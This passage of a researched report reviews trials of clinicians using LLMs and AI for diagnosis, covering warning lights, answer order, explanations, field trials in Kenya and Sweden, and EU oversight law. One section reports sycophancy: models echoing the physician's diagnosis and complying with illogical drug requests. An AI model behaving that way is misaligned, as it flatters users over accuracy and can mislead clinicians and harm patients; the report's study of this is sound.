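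- *The patient doesn't fit the textbook.* In the hospital notes, the diseases that LLMs found were those in which the patient had many of the documented features. They tended to miss patients with vaguer or less typical signs.
- *The answer changes when someone asks again.* Yu and colleagues put each case to each model five times. Two of GPT-4o's lists of ten typically had only two or three diagnoses in common. This can mean that many diseases fit the patient about equally well.

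Inconsistent answers are the least reliable of these signs. Among the seven LLMs, the more accurate ones tended to give less consistent lists, so a model that repeats its answers isn't necessarily right. Combining several lists may also be more useful than relying on one, since each may include the right disease when others miss it, though the doctor then has more suggestions to rule out.

Most of these signs should also lower a doctor's confidence in their own judgment. Sparse notes and an odd presentation make diagnosis hard for doctors too, and the blood disease study found that doctors and models often struggled with the same patients. A doctor who rejects the model's answer for one of these reasons needs other evidence, such as a fuller history, a specialist's opinion or a test for the particular disease, rather than a return to their own first guess.

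About 80% of rare diseases are genetic, according to Faviez and colleagues, so a genetic test can often settle the diagnosis. One of Hallowell and colleagues' interviewees thought face-recognition software was helpful as long as doctors could still confirm its answers this way. But the test has to be able to detect the suspected disorder. Chen and colleagues describe a patient who had an overgrowth of fatty tissue on the left side of the body for 16 years. Genetic tests on the patient's blood had found nothing. Given the record of the first visit, RaDaR suggested a disorder caused by a mutation present in only some of the body's cells, which blood tests often miss. The doctors first considered this disorder at the fourth visit, and a test on a tissue sample later supported the diagnosis. A doctor who had checked RaDaR's suggestion against the earlier blood tests might well have rejected it.

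## Which warnings, explanations and orders of work help?

Signs of a likely error help only doctors who look for them, and busy doctors may not. Supporters of safer workflows want the software to help by showing a warning beside its output, explaining the output, or withholding it until the doctor has recorded an answer. Experiments on these measures have had mixed results, partly because what helps one kind of user can mislead another.

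### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who had earlier tested flawed ChatGPT advice in Pakistan, tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

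The trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva publishes under the same title, explains how the light was meant to work. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the advice, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is higher but short of 100%, and green only if all three models are completely confident. If ChatGPT's test accuracy were 85%, for example, the light would behave like this:

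| Ratings from the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 40% | 70% | Red |
| 95%, 90%, 85% | 90% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 87% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The second and third rows get the same colour, although one model gave a very low rating in the third row. Basing the colour on the lowest rating instead of the average would reveal such cases but turn the light red more often.

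One of the raters, GPT-5.1, is also the model that gave the advice. That probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating claims it might never have made. On a ward, it would be rating its own mistakes, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could also lead it to rate that diagnosis highly.

The other two models can make the same mistake. All three receive the same description of the patient, so none can account for a recent trip to the tropics if the notes omit it. They were presumably also trained on much of the same medical literature, which could mislead them all about a disease whose treatment has just changed. Suppose each model wrongly approves 20 out of 100 bad recommendations. On average, all three will approve fewer than one of the 100 if their mistakes are independent, but 20 if they all fail on the same recommendations.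 The physician would then see three models apparently confirming each of those 20.

The trial can't show which of the two additions helped, because no group saw just one. This matters to a hospital because a test score is easy to display, but the light needs three more models to assess every output. The light probably helped more, since the test score was the same for all six cases and couldn't help a physician decide which advice to doubt. A trial with four groups (neither addition, the score, the light, or both) would separate their effects. With 72 physicians, each group would have only 18, but researchers could still compare the 36 who were shown the light with the 36 who weren't.

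It is also unclear whether the light made physicians more careful or only showed them which advice was wrong. If the three models can identify the bad advice by themselves, a hospital might do better to have them correct it before a physician sees it.

If the score weights all six cases equally and the warnings didn't affect the three with sound advice, the gain on those with flawed advice was about 15 points. That would be roughly two thirds of the loss from flawed advice in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models. The confidence interval allows for a gain of less than 3 points on the cases with flawed advice. Physicians needed at least 10 hours of training in using LLMs to take part, so the warnings might work differently for people without it.

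Red lights would also be less reliable in practice than in the trial, where half of the advice was wrong, because errors should be much rarer. Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 outputs, and the light turns red for 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The doctor will see 135 red lights, of which 40, or 30%, mark real errors. At the trial's error rate, 89% would. If the doctor spends four extra minutes on each of the 135, the checks take nine hours, or 13.5 minutes for each error flagged. That is a short time to spend catching an error with a dangerous drug, but a long time for one in a draft letter.

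### Who should answer first?

Changing the order of work needs no extra models. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders with 70 US physicians, who had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs and criticise both. One group read the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group answered first using ordinary reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and could then revise their answers.

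Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first averaged 75% before using the AI and 82% after revising. The AI alone did at least as well as either group. The difference between the two orders was not significant, with a confidence interval running from 1.7 points in favour of the clinician going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller but important one.

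The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

The 75% is the average of the clinician-first group's own initial answers, not the result of a separate control group, so part of their improvement may have come from looking at each case twice. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

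Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors, and their AI did well on these cases, so physicians took little risk by reading its answer first. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both orders with an AI that was wrong about a fifth of the time. When the AI was wrong, both primary care physicians and people without medical training did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

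The two results are compatible, since an early suggestion can help when it is right and harm when it is wrong. If seeing the AI first raised a physician's accuracy by 4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12 points when it was wrong, showing the AI first would be better on average only if the AI was right more than 75% of the time. A hospital would need to know both effects and its own model's accuracy to choose an order on these grounds.

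### When judging first doesn't help

Bihorac cites a review by W. Michael Brode that recommends forming an assessment before consulting AI, but she also describes an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues (2026) in which recording their own judgment first did not improve physicians' overall accuracy. The 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while the AI advising them became less and less reliable.

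One possible reason is that a physician's first judgment exposes a failing model only if that judgment is good. For example, the accuracy of an AI that classifies heart sounds as normal or abnormal might fall from 90% to 50%. If physicians' errors are independent of the AI's, a physician who is right 95% of the time will disagree with it on 14 of 100 recordings before the drop and 50 after, and will surely notice the change. A physician who is right only 60% of the time will disagree with it on 42 before and 50 after, and probably won't notice.

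This fits the intensive care simulation, in which physicians stopped most of the dangerous doses just after choosing a dose themselves. Setting doses was part of their daily work. For a doctor working outside their own field, a first judgment may be little more than a guess, even when written down.

Judging first may also take longer. In Everett's trial, physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on each case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew from 57 to 92 seconds and became statistically significant after the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, but excluding people from one group can distort a comparison.

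### Models that repeat the doctor's answer

Having the clinician answer first keeps the AI from influencing the clinician's answer, but the clinician's answer can then influence the AI's. In Everett's trial, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them and 3% when it was not.

The researchers checked 29 cases from each group, so the percentages represent 14 cases and 1 case. The lower figure comes from comparing lists the AI produced without seeing a clinician's answer with what clinicians in the other group wrote about the same cases. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample came from two of the six written cases, so the exact percentages may not hold for others, but the gap in diagnoses is too large to be due to chance.

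How an LLM works helps explain the repetition. It generates each word based on all the text it has received, including the physician's list, and an instruction to disregard the list doesn't remove it from that text. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The resulting tendency to agree with the user is called *sycophancy*.

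Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes an extreme case involving five older LLMs. The researchers first confirmed that the models could match brand-name drugs to their generic names, such as Tylenol to acetaminophen. They then made 50 illogical requests, such as for a note that warned people about new side effects of Tylenol and told them to take acetaminophen instead. The three GPT models complied every time. Even the most resistant model, a version of Llama designed to withhold medical advice, complied with 42% of the requests.

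When the researchers told the GPT models they could refuse and asked them to recall the relevant facts first, the models refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. Extra training raised refusals to 99–100% in the two models that received it, without making them worse at other tasks. Newer models may be less compliant, but a doctor can't easily tell from an agreeable answer whether the model has assessed the case.

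How much an AI's agreement should reassure a physician depends on whether the AI has already seen the physician's diagnosis. Suppose a physician's leading diagnosis is right 70% of the time, and an AI that hasn't seen it lists the same diagnosis in 90% of cases where the physician is right and 30% of cases where the physician is wrong. When the AI lists the diagnosis, the chance that the physician is right rises from 70% to about 88%. If the AI has seen the diagnosis and lists it in 97% of cases where the physician is right and 80% of cases where the physician is wrong, the chance rises only to 74%.

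Neither order in Everett's trial kept both answers independent. Software could keep them independent by asking the physician for an answer, sending the AI only the case, and then showing the two answers side by side. This would take the physician no longer than answering first does now. Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask for a demonstration of this before buying a diagnostic tool. Without such software, a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot should describe the findings in a new conversation and leave out the suspected diagnosis.

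### Explanations for patients and for doctors

Explanations seem likely to reduce blind trust, because a doctor who can see the AI's reasons should be able to spot a bad one. Xu and colleagues tested this with four displays. The simplest showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others added a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by an LLM.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI classified 10 of them correctly. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's output.

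| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With LLM's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM's reasons produced both the largest gains and the largest losses. The net effect was positive only because the LLM was right five times as often as it was wrong. People followed its advice more closely when it gave reasons, but the reasons didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

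In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with the prediction alone, benefited least from the LLM's explanations, and resisted the incorrect ones. The study's lead author, Orson Xu, told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

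That may be so, but physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose, because bad advice doesn't make someone less accurate if they would have misdiagnosed the rash anyway. The untrained people in the first experiment started at about 70%, so wrong advice could reduce their accuracy much more. Xu and colleagues caution that the two experiments aren't directly comparable. A fairer test of physicians' resistance would use diseases they usually recognise. Jabbour's experiment used such a task, respiratory failure, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from a biased model's advice.

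Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI, and each of the other three saw a different kind of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation, and 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI.

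Part of the advantage may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and in 75% when it answered directly. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference, but not when they compared only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. That comparison left out many of the cases where the AI could have made a difference, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

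Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with a list of five possible diagnoses. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning adopted it 30% of the time, about the same as those who saw little or no explanation (25% to 31%). Those who saw the list adopted a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. The errors were not on the same cases in every group, but the result is a reason to be careful with lists. Five named diseases can look like a complete set of possibilities, so a doctor may stop thinking of others.

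### Explanations for students

Students have less knowledge to check an explanation against. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, the 37 students given no explanation answered 21% of the questions correctly, compared with 23% for the 37 given correct AI explanations and 9% for the 37 given misleading ones (Solan, 2026, *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*). Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about half a point on a three-point scale.

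In Solan's figures, about 64% of answers in the group given misleading explanations were the wrong option that the explanation promoted, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. The correct explanations raised the share of right answers by only two points. They would probably have raised it much more if they had promoted the right option as plainly as the misleading ones promoted a wrong one. The trial is therefore good evidence that a false explanation can mislead a beginner, but weaker evidence that correct explanations are useless.

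In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students choose drugs for 15 written cases with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. To isolate the effect of explanations, they showed all the students the AI's recommendation but only some of them its reasons. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. With effects of that size, explanations help on average as long as the model is right more than 44% of the time.

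But the effect differed greatly between students. Among the more competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves, explanations raised scores by 3.6 points when the advice was right and lowered them by 12.4 when it was wrong. For these students, the model would have to be right 78% of the time before explanations did more good than harm, and GPT-4o was right less often than that. Weak but overconfident students gained the most. Good students have more right answers to lose, so expertise does not always protect them.

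Some students saw probabilities for the AI's top two choices, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. Explanations of wrong advice lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw one recommendation. Khanna and colleagues think the explanation turned the stated uncertainty into false certainty. A probability from the model that gives the advice therefore can't replace an outside check, such as the ratings behind the traffic light.

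### Why a persuasive reason isn't evidence

A convincing explanation should raise a doctor's confidence only if right answers come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. The odds formula for diagnostic tests applies here too:

odds that the advice is right after a convincing explanation = odds before × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

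Suppose a colleague is right 73% of the time and gives convincing reasons for 90% of their right answers but only 45% of their wrong ones, because they hesitate when they are unsure. When they give convincing reasons, the chance that they are right rises from 73% to 84%. If an LLM is also right 73% of the time but gives convincing reasons for 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, the chance stays at 73%.

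Khanna and colleagues argue that LLMs are like this second case. An LLM bases its explanation on the description of the patient, not on the true diagnosis, so its prose can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. When the explained advice was right, their students changed their minds as if it came from a model that was 88% accurate. When it was wrong, they did so as if the model was 79% accurate. They trusted the wrong advice slightly less, but trusted both too much.

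The content of an explanation can still be useful if the doctor checks two things. The first is whether the stated finding is true of this patient. In the myasthenia gravis case, the advice relied on an electrical muscle test that wasn't in the record. The second is whether the finding favours this diagnosis over the alternatives. In one of Xu's cases, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the LLM's explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. This was a poor reason to prefer melanoma, because harmless irregular moles can look like that too.

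Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, give an example of a reason that passes both checks. The patient was a woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. One version of an OpenAI model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. Another version, which could search for sources, found a guideline that warned against adenosine in people with asthma and recommended verapamil instead. A doctor can confirm the asthma in the record and the warning in the guideline. However, the three physicians in the study also ranked some of this version's wrong answers above those of the other models, so visible sources help only if someone reads them.

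### Choosing a device

The trials support different devices for different users, and the costs in time vary.

| Device | Who may benefit | Main reason for doubt | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score and traffic light | Physicians with some training in AI | The trial used planted errors, which other models may find easy to spot | Seconds to read, plus a check after each red light |
| AI answers first | Physicians using a model that is usually right | Does more harm when the model is wrong | None, and perhaps a saving |
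| Clinician answers first | Doctors who can judge the case unaided | Did not raise accuracy with heart sounds | Perhaps 1 to 1.5 minutes per case |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Specialists who can check each step | Did not clearly help them reject wrong answers | About half a minute of reading |
| Prediction without reasons | Primary care physicians looking at skin disease | They had little accuracy to lose | None |

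The traffic light has the most direct support because it improved physicians' scores when half of the advice was wrong. A hospital that adopts it should first test it on the real mistakes of the hospital's own model. For patients and junior students, a fluent explanation is the riskiest addition. A teacher who wants students to learn from an explanation should have them answer before they read it, then check its claims against the case.

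Asking doctors to answer before they see the AI's answer makes most sense for decisions they know how to make and where an error would be dangerous. If this takes 57 to 92 seconds longer per case, doing it for 20 cases a day would add 19 to 31 minutes to a doctor's work. Doing it only for the five cases where an error would be most dangerous would add about five to eight minutes.

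## Does a clinician's review make the result better or worse?

Having a doctor answer first, or check the advice after a red light, is worth the time only if it improves the result. To find out, researchers have to compare the clinician alone, the model alone, and both together. The pair can do better than the clinician alone but worse than the model alone, as in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues.

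### Results on written cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

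The physicians may never have seen the good answers that GPT-4 gave when working alone. For GPT-4's solo attempts, the researchers refined a prompt over several versions and pasted in the whole case with its questions. The physicians had an ordinary chatbot and could ask it whatever they liked, and 9 of the 25 had used one no more than once before. Two possible reasons they did worse than GPT-4 alone are that they prompted it poorly and that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

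The scoring also favoured the chatbot. The final diagnosis was worth at most 2 points per case, while listing findings for and against three possible diagnoses was worth up to 12. GPT-4 can list such findings in seconds, but the physicians spent about nine minutes on each case and may not have written down everything they knew.

Everett and colleagues later used the same cases and scoring, but their software gave every physician a prepared analysis. The AI alone averaged 87%, slightly more than the physicians, whether they or the AI went first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract reports 90% for the AI, which appears to be its median of 89.5% rounded up. The physicians' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer comparison.

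Everett and colleagues credit the design of their software for the improvement over Goh's trial. That is plausible, but more of the physicians in their trial used generative AI at least weekly (about 39%, compared with 16% in Goh's).

The gap was wider in a recent study of treatment plans. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 physicians to plan treatment for difficult lung cancer cases. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how fully each plan met an expert panel's requirements. Physicians averaged 53 unaided, 61 with reference material and 66 with an AI system that used the same material. The AI's own plans scored about 85, although they were shorter than the physicians'. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, a medical technology company, and the team was testing its own system.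 A physician may also lose points by leaving out a fallback plan that seems too obvious to write down.

The table also includes Chanda's experiment. The last column shows how much of the distance between clinician and model the pair covered.

| | Clinician alone | Both | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh (medians) | 74 | 76 | 92 | 11% |
| Everett, clinician first | 75 | 82 | 87 | 58% |
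| Everett, AI first | 75 | 85 | 87 | 83% |
| Chanda | 71 | 83 | about 87.5 | 71% |
| Wang | 53 | 66 | about 85 | 40% |

The clinician and model together never did better than the model alone. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which similarly found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two together rarely do better than either alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output, which fits the direction of Everett's results.

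### Average gains and the next hospital

Whether clinicians do better with AI than without it is a separate question, and two reviews that pooled earlier studies reached conclusions of differing certainty. A meta-analysis co-authored by Stefan Feuerriegel combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that LLMs improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). With that gain, the average physician using an LLM would do better than about 58% of physicians without one. The gain would equal about 3 points on Goh's scoring scale.

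According to Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), a January 2026 meta-analysis in *npj Digital Medicine* found suggestive evidence of benefits for diagnosis, patient management and documentation. However, the 95% prediction intervals for diagnosis and management included no effect.

A confidence interval gives a probable range for the average effect, and a prediction interval gives one for the effect in a new setting. Suppose the average gain across many hospitals is 3 points, with a confidence interval of 1 to 5 and a prediction interval of −5 to 11. LLMs would then help on average, but doctors at the next hospital to adopt one could still do worse.

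Results vary between experiments. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists' accuracy clearly improved when they saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, but the model's answers alone improved it by only 5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 11.8. The task also matters. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cites a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

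### Why written cases flatter the model

Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in every case. The researchers replaced telltale medical terms in the cases with plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash", but someone still had to examine the patient, notice the rash and decide that it mattered. The model's score of 92% therefore depended partly on clinicians' work.

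Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases when the notes contain the decisive finding and 60% when they don't. It scores 90% on written cases that always include the finding. If clinicians notice and record the finding in only 70% of real patients, the model's accuracy falls to 81%. A better model might narrow the difference, but it would still lack the decisive finding for the other 30% of patients.

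Researchers also need cases with known answers so that they can mark doctors' responses. Many patients in general practice get better before anyone works out what they had, so they seldom become test cases. Goh's team also left out simple cases with few plausible diagnoses and exceedingly rare diseases. Doctors lose some of their usual advantages on the remaining cases because they can't ask another question, repeat an examination or see how the patient is doing next week.

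Notes from working clinics can be messy. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics where staff could ask GPT-4o for advice. The reviewers judged 23% of the clinicians' original notes inadequate or in need of significant improvement. GPT-4o misread "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude.

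GPT-4o performed fairly well overall. Only 3.4% of its responses contained hallucinations, and 99% followed local guidelines. But 7.8% included a recommendation that the reviewers considered potentially harmful, so following the guidelines didn't guarantee safe advice.

Few researchers have tested LLMs on patients in randomised trials. France's Institut national du cancer summarises a review of 4,609 clinical studies of LLMs published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

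### Patients in Kenya

The same Kenyan clinics have since provided some of the best evidence on patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that in an initial study of about 40,000 visits, clinicians with a later version of the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Half had GPT-4o built into their record system. It read their notes as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice, which they could ignore. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days later.

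The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the odds were 23% lower with AI (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably changed because of differences between the clinics and officers. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's.

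The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Patients may have fared slightly better, but the trial doesn't establish this. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They found no sign that the AI had caused serious harm, but a trial of this size could detect such harm only if it were fairly common.

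Expert reviewers read 2,000 of the records and found that officers with AI were more likely to have written an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care. The earlier study's fall in errors may also have depended on how the tool was introduced, since the clinics actively encouraged clinicians to use it, whereas the trial added no incentives.

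### Breast screening

The largest completed trial took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

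Earlier results showed that, with AI, radiologists detected 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The final results, published in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

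The 12% reduction in interval cancers in AusDoc's headline is uncertain, with a confidence interval running from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial aimed to show that AI didn't make interval cancers more than 20% more common, and it succeeded.

The rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it, and about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have surfaced later, when they were harder to treat, and some might never have caused problems. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish these cases. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also notes that the trial used a single AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

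In another Swedish trial, researchers used AI to look for women whose cancers mammography might have missed. UA.News' *Sweden* reports that the AI classified 7.6% of 59,810 women with clear mammograms as high risk, and the researchers offered a random selection of these women an MRI scan. Late detection, which included interval cancers and larger tumours, fell from 26 to 5 per 1,000. The trial tested the extra scan, not the radiologists' review. But among women the AI classified as low risk, the late-detection rate was just under 3 per 1,000, so the model had picked out a group whose original readings were wrongly reassuring.

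The Kenyan trial and the Swedish trial of mammogram reading compared clinicians with and without AI. Neither had a group in which the model decided alone, so neither shows whether the clinician improved on the model. A much larger British trial, with nearly 700,000 women, will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most mammograms (NHS England, *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*). It won't show whether clinicians improve on the model either, because a specialist will still see every scan.

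To test what the clinician contributes, a study would need a group in which no radiologist read certain scans. The Spanish screening study came closer to this because AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, but whether its result was better depends partly on how many extra recalls are acceptable for detecting one more cancer.

### When advice is followed but not useful

Researchers often measure whether clinicians accept a model's correct advice and reject its mistakes. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that this measure of reliance can miss whether the advice helped. Suppose a model wrongly suggests a blood clot in the lung. The doctor doubts it but orders a scan to be safe, and the scan reveals an unsuspected pneumonia. A reliance measure would record that the doctor correctly rejected the diagnosis, but not that the wrong suggestion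 helped the patient.

A correct suggestion can also be useless. If a model recommends an antibiotic just after the doctor has ordered it, the recommendation matches the doctor's decision but changes nothing for the patient. Doctors also often follow only part of the advice. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers looked at 1,000 red alerts and found that officers had partly followed 57% of them. These partial responses don't fit into a simple count of acceptances and rejections.

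The earlier Kenyan study shows that such a count can be misleading. Clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations, or 58%. But of the 547 cases where their own notes contained a risk to the patient, the AI's advice led them to reduce or remove it in only 118, or 22%. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

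Much of the clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice could have been a less alarming preference for leaving the plan unchanged. When the researchers reviewed the most serious of the harmful recommendations, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, but had to change the plan to use good advice. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all consultations.

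Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep reliance measures, which can still expose a problem. Nina Kottler told Knowable Magazine that if radiologists accept 99 of 100 results from a tool that is right 95% of the time, someone should talk to them. They must be accepting at least four wrong results per 100.

Usefulness is harder to measure than reliance, and clinicians' opinions are a poor measure of it. In the study of 40,000 visits, every clinician surveyed who had the AI said it improved the quality of care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. But the randomised trial of a nearly identical tool found no clear difference in patient outcomes.

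### What to teach clinicians to doubt

On written cases, clinicians scored below the model, and they would probably have fallen further behind if they had doubted all of its advice more strongly. The Kenyan red alerts suggest a similar problem with real patients. Reviewers rated 918 of the 1,000 outputs as safe or mostly safe, 40 as neutral and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe. The officers fully followed only 195, and the reviewers considered 716 of their decisions unjustified.

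At most 82 of those 716 decisions can have involved unsafe or neutral advice, so at least 634 involved safe advice. Since the officers fully followed only 195 outputs, they did not fully follow safe advice in at least 439 of the unjustified decisions. A course that simply made these officers more suspicious would probably have made this worse, but accepting every output would have meant following the 42 unsafe ones too.

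Clinicians are most likely to improve on a model's output when they have or can get information the model lacks. In the earlier Kenyan study, GPT-4o's advice on a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen omitted a pregnancy test. A clinician might think of the test from general knowledge, but could also ask the woman when her last period was.

Teachers could have a trainee interview a simulated patient, write the notes and give them to the model. Before accepting or rejecting the model's answer, the trainee would go back to the patient with one question or examination that could change that answer. This would teach the trainee to doubt their own notes as well as the model, which a finished written case can't do.

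For each case, the teacher should mark the trainee's answer before seeing the model's, the model's answer, and the trainee's final answer. Over enough cases, this shows whether the trainee's review improves on the model's answers. A trainee whose changes mostly replace right answers with wrong ones needs more practice in examining patients and weighing the findings.

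## What a hospital should tell clinicians about a model

Trainees can learn to go back to the patient before accepting a model's answer, but examining the patient won't show them that a classifier learned to recognise a disease from 38 examples, or that it misses more pneumonia on portable X-rays than on standard ones. The doctor reading the X-ray needs to be told how many examples of the disease the model was trained on, which the developer knows, and how often it misses pneumonia on each type of X-ray, which the hospital can measure.

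### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on such systems), and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Hospitals must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents.

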